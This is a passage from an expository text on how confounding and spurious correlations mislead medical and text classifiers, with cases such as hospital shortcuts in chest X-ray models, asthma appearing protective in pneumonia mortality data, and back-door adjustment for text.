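The hospitals differ in many ways besides their pneumonia rates. To isolate the effect of the rates, Zech and colleagues drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two large hospitals. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied. The last column shows our own calculation of the AUROC for a rule that predicts pneumonia from the hospital alone.

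| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC at Indiana | Hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |

The network did better on new patients from the same two hospitals when the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, whichever hospital had the higher rate. When the two rates differed most, a prediction based only on the hospital would do better than the network trained on equal rates. None of the network's gain carried over to patients in Indiana.

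This is strong evidence that differences in prevalence cause networks to use the hospital as a cue, but weaker evidence that using the cue harms performance elsewhere. All four unbalanced networks scored lower at Indiana than the balanced one, but Indiana had only 39 positive images, so the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest score, 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network). Zech and colleagues report significance tests comparing each network's scores inside and outside its training hospitals, but none comparing the networks' Indiana scores with each other.

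### Hip fractures and matched test sets

A low score at another hospital doesn't reveal which variables a model relied on. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, approached this by changing the test set instead of the hospital. They used 23,557 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai system, about 3% of which showed a fracture, and trained models to predict 20 different things from the image alone:

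- whether there was a fracture;
- five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall);
- 14 facts about the care process, including the scanner, the department, the technician, the radiation dose, the day of the week and how long the patient waited for the scan.

All 20 models did better than chance. They predicted the scanner model almost perfectly (AUROC 1.00), and they predicted whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79) about as well as whether the hip was broken (0.78). Most of the patient and process variables were also associated with fracture. A model given only the process variables predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

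The fracture model could have reached 0.78 by using the appearance of the bones, clues to the patient's circumstances, or both. To separate these explanations, Badgeley and colleagues kept all 207 fracture images in the test set and paired each with the most similar image without a fracture. They repeated this several times, matching on more variables each time.

| Images without a fracture | AUROC of the fracture model |
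|---|---|
| All of them | 0.78 |
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and process variables | 0.52 |

Matching works by removing the association between a variable and the label. In a hypothetical hospital, 80 of 100 patients with a fracture and 300 of 900 without one are X-rayed on scanner A, and the rest on scanner B. A model that recognises only the scanner has an AUROC of 0.73. If we keep only 100 of the patients without a fracture, 80 from scanner A and 20 from scanner B, the scanner no longer distinguishes the groups and the model's AUROC drops to 0.5. Any AUROC above 0.5 on the matched set must come from something other than the scanner.

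A model that scores well on a matched set may still be detecting something other than the fracture. Suppose 60% of patients with a fracture and 20% of those without one arrive on a stretcher, regardless of scanner, and that the stretcher is visible at the edge of the image. If nobody recorded which patients were on stretchers, researchers cannot match on that variable. A model that recognises only stretchers would then score 0.70 on the matched set and appear to detect fractures. Matching can therefore show that a model depends on recorded variables, but a good score on a matched set cannot rule out dependence on unrecorded ones. For example, someone who had recorded only age and sex would have concluded from that row of the table that the model was sound.

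Badgeley and colleagues also tested a hip fracture model that Gale and colleagues had built in Australia. Its AUROC was 0.99 both with and without matching. This test was less strict because fewer variables were available to match on, but a score this high would be hard to reach from the patient's circumstances alone. Gale's model located the hip joint, cropped the image around it, and processed the crop at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, whereas Badgeley's model used the whole image, shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels.

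The design of Badgeley's model probably increased its reliance on confounders. A pre-trained network turned each image into 2,048 numbers, and the fracture model received only the ten combinations of those numbers that varied most between images. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten. A small crack in a bone changes few pixels, so this compression may have discarded it. The result of 0.52 shows that a model can get respectable test scores almost entirely from confounders, but it doesn't show that image models generally do.

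### COVID-19 and the limits of external tests

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. Their training data often combined positive images from one source with negative images from another, so the source predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, mostly cropped from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 pre-pandemic images from the NIH. Their network performed very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on images from hospitals in Valencia, Spain.

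They expected data from a single region to avoid this, so they trained a second network on the Valencian images, where the positive and negative cases came from the same area and the same research team published both. It also did well on its own data and poorly elsewhere. The negative images all came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods. The source therefore still differed systematically between sick and healthy patients.

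DeGrave and colleagues checked several other explanations. Simpler networks had the same problem. So did networks tested only on positive cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which makes it less likely that the new hospitals' patients had less visible disease. The researchers also mapped the pixels that mattered to the network, and the maps often highlighted the left and right markers. Such maps are weak evidence alone, as the watermark experiment showed, but the researchers also swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell to about 1/280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

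In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) cropped every image to the lungs before training, which removes most markers. When the positive and negative cases came from unrelated sources, AUROC was still 1.00 on images from the training sources, but 0.38 on images from new ones, which is worse than guessing. When both classes came from the Valencia region, the scores were 0.96 and 0.63, so using data from one region helped somewhat but did not solve the problem. The two studies share the Valencian collections, so they don't independently confirm each other on this point. Cropping may have helped Gale's fracture model, but here the lungs themselves carried enough traces of the source for the model to learn from.

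After further training on 80 images of each class from unseen sources, Ben Ahmed's network performed better on images from those sources. The researchers could not determine whether it had learned signs of disease or merely the shortcuts that work on them.

Testing at another hospital can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both new and familiar hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both places, a network that recognises men will pass the external test. Zech and colleagues describe a similar problem with chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that detects the tube may work at every hospital but be useless in an emergency department, where patients do not have the tube yet.

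### When the best model on average is worse for most images

More accurate models may still rely on these shortcuts. In many benchmarks, the models that are most accurate on the training distribution are also the most accurate on a new one, and researchers have taken this as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that averaging over a whole test set can create this pattern.

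They trained 1,800 networks of many designs on four pooled collections of chest X-rays to decide whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested the networks on 71,433 images from a fifth collection, MIMIC-CXR. Networks that were more accurate on the first four collections usually also did better on the fifth, with a correlation of 0.86.

The researchers next searched for a subset of the new images where the opposite was true. Each image gets a weight between 0 and 1, and $s$ is the list of weights. The search minimises

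$$\mathrm{corr}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{train}},\mathrm{acc}_{s})+\lambda\,(S-\lVert s\rVert_1)^2$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{train}}$ is each network's accuracy on held-out images from the training collections (after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 1), and $\mathrm{acc}_{s}$ is its accuracy on the selected new images. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the number of selected images close to a chosen size $S$. When $S$ was 55,000, or 77% of the images, the correlation was −0.60. Networks that were more accurate overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura (the lining of the lungs) and on those with a widened central chest.

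Several checks suggest that a search like this is not bound to succeed. The researchers measured the correlation on networks that had played no part in choosing the images. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the hardest images had a correlation near zero. The largest subset with a clear reversal ranged from 6% of a benchmark of drawings and photographs to about 75% of the chest X-rays. In the conference abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues claim only that the usual positive correlation "can be an artifact" of averaging.

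MIT's own news article, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), makes the stronger claim that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another. The correlation of −0.60 means only that networks that were more accurate on the training collections tended to be less accurate on the selected images as a group. The best network didn't necessarily come last or fail on each of those patients. The finding also concerns images rather than patients, and the training data came from four collections rather than one hospital.

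A negative correlation shows that choosing the network with the best average performance can make predictions worse for a large group of patients, even if that average comes from an external test. It does not identify the feature responsible. The search also needs the correct labels for the new images, so a hospital cannot use it to find out in advance which patients a network will fail.

### Site signatures in foundation models

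Many medical imaging researchers now start from a foundation model, a large network pre-trained on huge numbers of mostly unlabelled images, and train only a small classifier on top. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* explains that these models can be expected to be less sensitive to differences between sites because their pre-training images come from many laboratories and scanners. It also cites an independent benchmark in which performance still varied appreciably across sites.

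Most of the evidence on site signatures comes from microscope images of tissue rather than X-rays. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examines ten models, each of which converts an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images that a model treats as similar have embeddings close together. For each image, the researchers counted how many of its nearest neighbours shared its cancer type and how many came from the same medical centre. In every model except Virchow2, the centre had more influence than the cancer type on which images were among the 200 closest.

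An embedding can contain a site signature that a classifier doesn't use. If every hospital in the training data has the same rate of disease, the hospital doesn't help predict disease and ERM gains little by relying on it, as with the balanced sample in Zech's experiment. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, draw the same distinction between encoding and use for patient characteristics. But a classifier trained on unbalanced data can use the signature as a shortcut. *Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images* reports that models such as Phikon-v2 often encode the site that submitted the tissue, and that this can reduce performance across sites.

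Foundation models lose more performance on some tasks than on others in practice. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance* compares seven models on 14 types of soft tissue tumour. The foundation models were more robust than an older network, but even the best lost 6% to 10% of their accuracy on slides that other institutions had stained. Adding a few of those slides to the classifier's training data restored much of the lost accuracy. Newer models therefore still have the problem that Zech and colleagues found in 2018, but to a lesser degree.

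### When removing the information costs accuracy

Training a network to remove all trace of the hospital, the scanner and the patient's age from its internal representation can fail completely as a remedy for confounding. In the first COVID-19 dataset, an image's source determined its label, so removing all information about the source would also have removed the difference between sick and healthy patients.

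Even when a confounder's influence can be removed, doing so can discard useful information. In UK Biobank, for example, regressing out age made it harder to predict who smokes. In *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) explain when to keep such a variable. They consider a disease $y$ that affects a measurement $x$, such as an X-ray or an electrocardiogram (ECG), and a patient attribute $v$ that also affects $x$. The attribute can relate to the disease in two ways.

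| Relation | Example | What may change | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ causes $y$ | A high body mass index can thicken the heart muscle | $P(v)$ | Give the model $v$ as an input |
| $v$ and $y$ share a cause | Triage sends patients with a suspected fracture to a particular scanner | $P(v\mid y)$ | Make the model insensitive to $v$ |

The scanner example is ours. Bayes' rule shows why the remedies differ:

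$$P(y\mid x,v)=\frac{P(x\mid y,v)\,P(y\mid v)}{\sum_{y'}P(x\mid y',v)\,P(y'\mid v)}$$

If body mass index causes the disease, a heavier population differs only in $P(v)$. The formula doesn't contain $P(v)$, so a model that receives $v$ stays correct, as it did with social position in the bookshelf example. But if triage changes, $P(y\mid v)$ changes too, because the share of a given scanner's patients who have fractures is now different. A model that receives the scanner as an input still applies the old share.

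Blaas and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. In one, $v$ caused $y$ and 40% of the training population had the attribute. A model without $v$ did worse than guessing once more than 80% of the new population had the attribute. The model with $v$ remained as good as one built for the new population. In another simulation, $v$ and $y$ only shared a cause. Neither model was reliable, and a method that removes information about $v$ did slightly better than one that ignores $v$.

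On real data, giving a network the patient's age improved the results only slightly and not for every diagnosis, though it didn't hurt. Blaas and colleagues trained the network on 21,837 ECGs and raised the share of test patients over 74 from 25% to as much as 90%. They created this shift by resampling one dataset, which keeps the risk of disease at each age almost constant, so the test favoured including age.

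A radiologist who sees a high fracture score and knows the patient is old may adjust the risk upwards for age, although the score already reflects age as detected from the image. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this double counting by combining the image score with the patient's data as if the two were independent. This gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

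The hospital itself fits neither row of the table well. The same ages and body mass indices occur across hospitals, so a model can learn the risk at each value and apply it elsewhere, but the training data don't include a new hospital's pneumonia rate. Giving the model the hospital's name can help at the hospitals it trained on, as long as their rates stay the same. A new hospital would have to supply its own rate.

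Real shifts also tend to change several things at once. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied a model that recognises skin conditions from photographs. The accuracy gap between age groups was about 1 percentage point on patients from two American states and almost 13 points on patients in Colombia. In separate tests, the researchers found that the two sets of patients differed in age, in the rates of disease among patients of the same age and sex, and in the photographs of patients with the same condition. Adding age to the inputs would correct for the first difference but not for the other two.

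## Asthma, pneumonia deaths and unrecorded treatment

Unlike a chest tube, which is visible in an X-ray, most treatments leave no trace in a model's inputs. In a project from the 1990s, this made asthma appear to protect patients from dying of pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the case and proposes a type of model that makes such patterns easier to find.

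### Choosing who could stay at home

Researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, where care costs less and patients are usually more comfortable. They planned to predict each patient's probability of dying so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods, including logistic regression, a rule learner and a neural network. The data covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia who were inpatients at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each record had 46 findings, such as age, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients died. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

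The worst error here is to send home a patient who then dies, so the researchers counted deaths among the patients each model predicted would survive. Of the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. The neural networks ranked patients best. According to Caruana and colleagues, the networks' AUROC was about 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression on these data, and 0.86 compared with 0.77 on another pneumonia dataset.

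The doctors on the project wanted mortality in the low-risk group to be about 1%. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) achieved this with the rule learner by penalising a missed death 30 times as heavily as an unnecessary admission. The resulting rules put 1,521 test patients (35% of the total) in the low-risk group, and 15 of them died.

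On one of the project's datasets, the rule learner also learned a rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule reflected a real pattern in the data. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually admitted these patients directly to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

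Anyone could read this rule and delete it. The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern, and the team knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. But they could not tell what else the network had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also get more aggressive treatment, and the network might then recommend sending them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate than the network. The logistic regression model had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but the team could correct this by changing one weight.

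### Treatment on the path from asthma to survival

Intensive care is a mediator here:

asthma → intensive care → survival

It is not a confounder of the link between asthma and death, because it doesn't cause asthma. Asthma also affects survival directly, by making pneumonia more dangerous. If $t$ is the treatment, the identity for a missing variable becomes

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_t P(y\mid x,t)\,P(t\mid x)$$

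The factor $P(t\mid x)$ describes how doctors treat patients with findings $x$. If doctors start using the model to choose treatments, they change $P(t\mid x)$, and the learned $P(y\mid x)$ may no longer hold.

In these hospitals, having asthma may really have lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death, because it led to better care, whereas the shelves in the bookshelf example had no effect on gum health. The asthma correlation would then be causal but still spurious in the sense used here, because it can fail when hospitals change how they treat these patients.

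The explanation is plausible but not proven. Caruana and colleagues don't report how many asthma patients received intensive care, and intensive care isn't among the 46 findings. Selection could also contribute. If doctors admit asthma patients for milder pneumonia than they do other patients, the asthma patients in an inpatient database will be less ill on average, even if everyone gets the same care.

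Some invented figures show how the model fails if the explanation is right. They assume, for now, that patients who get intensive care are no sicker than others in the same row.

| Invented figures | Patients | Share in intensive care | Risk of death with it | Risk of death without it | Risk under usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 1,000 | 90% | 5% | 20% | 6.5% |
| No asthma | 9,000 | 10% | 4% | 12% | 11.2% |

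A model that receives only asthma status learns the risks in the last column. Its predictions are correct as long as doctors keep treating patients as before. Without intensive care, asthma patients are more likely to die than other patients, and their risk is three times what the model predicts.

Suppose the hospital trusts the model and gives the 900 intensive care places held by asthma patients to people without asthma, who have the higher predicted risk. Deaths among asthma patients rise from 65 to 200, while deaths among the others fall from 1,008 to 936, so 63 more people die in total. Each place lowers an asthma patient's risk of death by 15 percentage points but another patient's by only 8. The hospital needs to know how much a place would reduce each group's risk to allocate the places well, and the model's predictions don't include this information.

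### Predicting under a stated treatment

*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes risk "under current care" from "predictions under interventions". Ordinary training estimates the risk under current care, $P(y\mid x)$. To choose a treatment, doctors need $P(Y_t=1\mid x)$ for each option $t$, where $Y_t$ is the outcome a patient would have if given treatment $t$.

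Recording the treatment and adding it to the inputs does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose doctors withhold intensive care only from the mildest tenth of asthma patients, whose risk of death without it is 4%, while the average risk without it across all asthma patients is still 20%. The data then show 5% mortality among asthma patients in intensive care and 4% among the rest. A model that receives asthma status and treatment would predict a 4% risk for asthma patients without intensive care, making intensive care look slightly harmful. Severity now confounds the link between treatment and death, although treatment remains a mediator between asthma and death.

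Van Geloven and colleagues found a real example in PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it estimates a five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the estimate to 8%. People who take the medication are more likely to have had high blood pressure in the past, which the model omits. This history, rather than the medication, probably explains the difference.

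To predict under a stated treatment, one needs the other variables $w$ that influence both the doctor's decision and the outcome, such as severity. The risk is then

$$P(Y_t=1\mid x)=\sum_w P(y=1\mid x,w,t)\,P(w\mid x)$$

The formula averages over all patients with findings $x$, including those who did not get treatment $t$. It relies on several assumptions:

- There is no unmeasured confounding of treatment, so $x$ and $w$ together account for every common cause of treatment and outcome.
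- The way patients entered the data did not create an association between treatment and outcome.
- None of the variables in $x$ or $w$ is a consequence of the treatment.
- Patients of every kind had some chance of receiving each treatment.
- The treatment is specific enough that "giving it" means the same thing in the data and in the clinic.

The pneumonia data violate the fourth assumption completely. Every patient was in hospital, so the records could not show what would happen to similar patients at home, even if they had included every detail of the patients' care. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged that their rules assumed low-risk inpatients would do no worse as outpatients, and planned to check this on data that included both inpatients and outpatients. Such gaps remain common. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes of treatment with a heart-lung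 machine. All 58 included only patients who had received the treatment, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

The third assumption is also doubtful, because the database recorded each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, so some of the "admission" findings could already reflect treatment. A similar problem arose in a model of COVID-19 deaths trained on the records of over 17 million British adults, in which smokers appeared to have a lower risk than non-smokers. Because the model included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, it hid part of smoking's harm. Van Geloven and colleagues report that this finding almost led France to exclude smokers from its shielding policies.

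A randomised trial removes the need to measure $w$, because chance decides who gets the treatment. But trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patients, and doctors could hardly withhold intensive care at random from people they believe need it. Most projects therefore have to use ordinary records and justify each assumption.

### What the timing of a blood test reveals

Medical records reflect doctors' judgements even when nobody writes them down. Hospitals routinely take blood early in the morning so the results are ready for the ward round. A sample from the middle of the night often means that someone was worried about the patient. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time of day a doctor orders a test predicts mortality, in some cases better than the test result does.

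*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) studied this on a large scale, using 272 types of laboratory test and all 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated in one year. It compared how well the test results and the ordering patterns predicted survival three years later. The number of tests is also informative. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in class 4 of a scale anaesthetists use to grade illness had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in class 1, the healthiest. Researchers who keep only patients with plenty of data will therefore select sicker people.

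The pneumonia data contain the same kind of signal. The database used zero for both normal values and tests that nobody had ordered. Caruana and colleagues found that patients with a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors don't order this test for people who look healthy. If a hospital began testing everybody on arrival, a zero would no longer indicate that a doctor had seen no cause for concern. The model would lose this information even though the patients' health was the same as before.

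### Accurate after deployment, and harmful

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that checking a model's accuracy after deployment can fail to reveal that it is dangerous. They imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with a good prognosis. Fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis but respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

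We can add figures to this. Half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones, and radiotherapy helps only the second half.

| Invented figures | Survival, slow tumours | Survival, fast tumours | AUROC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| After: only slow tumours get it | 70% | 30% | 0.70 |

When patients with fast-growing tumours stop receiving treatment, 20 more of every 100 die within six months, and the model's AUROC rises. The model had already predicted worse outcomes for these patients, and withdrawing treatment made that prediction more accurate.

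Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that when doctors use a model to treat only patients with a good prognosis, its AUROC cannot fall after deployment if the treatment makes no group worse off. The proof assumes a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. The result holds however accurate the model was before deployment, so a good validation study offers no protection.

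When doctors treat high-risk patients, AUROC can fall instead. In the invented pneumonia hospital, moving the intensive care places lowers AUROC from 0.52 to 0.46 because the model now ranks the two groups in the wrong order. Monitoring could detect this failure, but only after more asthma patients had died. AUROC can also fall because doctors treat high-risk patients successfully, so fewer of them have the predicted outcome. A hospital that judged the model by AUROC might then withdraw it even though it was saving lives.

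A model is calibrated when its predicted risks match the observed risks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated only if, for every group of patients, either the treatment policy has not changed or the treatment makes no difference. In their setting, a model that stays perfectly calibrated has therefore improved nobody's outcome. The radiotherapy model would lose its calibration because it predicts 50% survival for fast tumours and only 30% now survive, but a model that improved survival would lose its calibration too.

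Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend measuring patient outcomes instead. In a cluster randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which doctors or other care-givers get access to the model, then compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other care-givers' patients. Comparing outcomes at one hospital before and after deployment is weaker, because other aspects of care may also have changed.

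Neither case documents actual harm. The pneumonia network never reached a clinical trial, and van Amsterdam and colleagues used proofs and simulations, not patient data. They showed that a model can cause harm while its accuracy stays stable, but not how often hospitals have deployed such models.

### Reading the model before using it

Caruana and colleagues proposed to keep the readability of the old rules without losing accuracy. Their model adds up separate contributions from each finding and from a few pairs of findings:

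$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death. Each $f_j$ can have any shape, and a doctor can inspect it as a graph of risk against a variable such as age or temperature. On the 14,199 pneumonia patients, the model had 56 such terms and an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression.

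The asthma graph again indicated a lower risk, as did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients in the latter two groups also get earlier or more aggressive care. The original project's team had missed both of these patterns, even though it already knew about the asthma problem. This is good evidence that readable models help, since the researchers found the patterns by looking at the graphs.

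Finding a wrong term is easier than correcting it. Caruana and colleagues suggest setting the asthma term to zero or having an expert redraw it to raise the risk. In the invented hospital, removing asthma from the model gives every patient a predicted risk of 10.7%, which is only about half the risk asthma patients would face without intensive care. The data don't contain the right value, so the expert has to get it elsewhere. Either change will also tend to lower the model's test score, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients. Anyone choosing by AUROC would therefore pick the original model, which treats asthma as protective.

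Retraining without the asthma feature can also mislead, because Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature can change the graphs of features correlated with it. Wheezing is among the 46 findings, so its graph might absorb part of the effect of asthma and again make sick patients look safe.

Checking every term in a model also takes reviewers time. The same researchers built a model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms, and illustrated it with the six largest contributions to the prediction for each of three patients. They suggest sorting terms by importance when there are too many to check. Sorting works well for explaining a typical prediction, but a term that endangers a small group can rank low if its importance is averaged over all patients.

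In a 2017 talk, Caruana argued that even a model with an AUROC of 0.95 and data from a million patients is not safe to use until an expert can understand and edit it. The requirement is sensible, but an expert will catch only what looks wrong to them. Suppose intensive care had lowered asthma patients' risk of death to 12% instead of 5%. Their risk under usual care would then be 12.8%, slightly above the 11.2% for everyone else. The graph would show asthma as a mild risk factor, as a doctor would expect, so nobody would have a reason to edit it, even though 20% of these patients would die without intensive care.

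## Text classifiers and a confounder recorded only in training

An expert who edits a model has to notice the confounder first. Repair is easier when researchers have already identified the confounder and recorded its value for every training example, even if they won't have that value for the people whose labels they later predict. This is often the case in text classification, where a team can ask a few thousand volunteers for their gender and home city, then apply its classifier to strangers for whom it has only posts.

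Landeiro and Culotta, in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016), studied three such tasks.

| Texts | Label | Confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets by 6,000 users | New York or Los Angeles | Gender |
| 50,000 film reviews | Positive or negative | Whether it is a horror film |
| Speeches in the Canadian Parliament | Liberal or Conservative | Whether the speaker's party governs |

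The classifier was logistic regression, which gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a text and converts the total into a probability.

For the tweets and reviews, they varied the link between label and confounder by choosing which examples to keep. In some tweet samples 90% of the men lived in New York, and in others only 10% did, but the overall shares of men and of New Yorkers were the same in training and test. When the link was reversed between training and test, ordinary logistic regression's accuracy on the tweets fell from about 85% to 60%.

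Landeiro and Culotta later called this "confounding shift", but it differs from the shift defined earlier. The share of men, $P(c)$, stays the same, while $P(y\mid c)$ changes. New York men write the same way in every sample, so $P(x\mid y,c)$ is fixed, but $P(y\mid x,c)$ depends on $P(y\mid c)$ and changes with it. Adding each user's gender as an input would therefore not stabilize the model's predictions, just as adding the scanner would not help after a change in triage.

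### Two words and two groups

To see what happens to the weights, suppose 70% of New Yorkers and 30% of Angelenos write "subway", regardless of gender, and 80% of women and 20% of men write "makeup", regardless of city. Suppose also that the training data contain 500 men, 450 of them in New York, and 500 women, 50 of them in New York.

Of the 500 New Yorkers, 450 × 20% + 50 × 80% = 130 write "makeup", or 26%, compared with 74% in Los Angeles. A model that receives only the words learns to associate "makeup" with Los Angeles. A model that also receives gender compares people of the same gender, among whom "makeup" is equally common in both cities.

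| Input | Weight towards New York, words only | Weight with gender as an input |
|---|---|---|
| "subway" | +1.69 | +1.69 |
| "makeup" | −2.09 | 0 |
| Being a man | – | +4.39 |

The words-only model gives "makeup" more weight than "subway", so it assigns everyone who writes "makeup" to Los Angeles and everyone else to New York. It is right for 74% of users in the training population, but would be right for 26% in a population where only a tenth of the men live in New York.

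### Predicting without knowing the group

The second model has better word weights, but it needs a gender for each new user. Landeiro and Culotta's solution is to compute the prediction for every possible value of the confounder and average the results, using the shares from the training data:

$$\hat{P}(y\mid x)=\sum_c P(y\mid x,c)\,P(c)$$

The ordinary $P(y\mid x)$ weights the same terms by $P(c\mid x)$. With those weights, "makeup" would make the user more likely to be a woman, and therefore more likely to live in Los Angeles, and the sum would again give the words-only prediction. With $P(c)$, the weights don't depend on the words. Someone who writes "subway" has a 95% chance of living in New York if male and 21% if female, and the average is 58% whether or not they also write "makeup". Without "subway", the average is 42%. The predicted city therefore depends only on "subway", and it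 is correct for 70% of users however gender and city are linked.

In causal inference, this formula is called back-door adjustment, and it estimates the probability of $y$ if somebody set $x$ to a given value, provided $c$ accounts for all the confounding. Landeiro and Culotta don't interpret it causally, since writing "subway" doesn't cause anyone to live in New York. As a prediction, 58% would be correct in a population where men and women used the same words but gender and city were linked as in training. None of the test samples is like that. If gender and city were unrelated, 70% of the people who write "subway" would live in New York, so 58% is too low, though it still leads to the right prediction. With less symmetrical figures, the average can lead to the wrong one.

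The adjustment can also lower accuracy when the new data resemble the training data. In the training population, "makeup" helps predict the city, and ignoring it lowers accuracy from 74% to 70%. On the real tweets, the loss was at most about 2 percentage points. Across 32 comparisons on tweets and reviews, each at a different level of mismatch, the adjusted model was significantly better in 19 and significantly worse in 8.

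These results come from a strengthened version of the method. The tweets contain about 22,000 different words, and logistic regression on so many inputs needs a penalty that keeps the weights small. The penalty spreads the gender signal over the gender input and words like "makeup", so those words keep some weight. Landeiro and Culotta therefore coded gender as 0 or 10 instead of 0 or 1. The gender input then has the same effect with a tenth of the weight, which cuts the penalty on that weight to a hundredth, so the model relies on the gender input before the words. At large mismatches, this version was about 20 points more accurate than unadjusted regression and about 15 points more accurate than the plain adjustment, so most of the gain came from the change in coding.

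### Shifts nobody arranged

The link between party and power changed in the Canadian data without any sampling by the researchers, because Liberals governed in the 36th Parliament and Conservatives in the 39th. The earlier speeches include no Liberals in opposition, so no adjustment can separate how Liberals speak from how governments speak when a model is trained on those speeches alone. Landeiro and Culotta gradually added speakers from the 39th Parliament to the training data. With five added, the best method was to discard examples until every combination of party and power was equally common, which beat the other methods by 5 to 15 points. Back-door adjustment did better once they had added 58.

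In *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (2018), the same researchers predicted the party of members of the US Congress from their tweets, with the topic (healthcare or not) as the confounder. They trained on tweets from late 2013 and tested on tweets by other members from 2014 to 2016. The correlation between party and topic differed by up to 0.4 between training and test, compared with up to 1.6 in the arranged samples. Even so, the unadjusted model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.785 without a shift to 0.64 at the largest shift. The adjusted model scored about 8 points higher at that shift, but its median advantage over all periods was slight.

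### Reweighting the training data

Another way to remove the link is to change how much each training example counts. Puli (2024), in *Unlocking AI outside the training distribution*, multiplies each example's loss by

$$w=\frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid c)}$$

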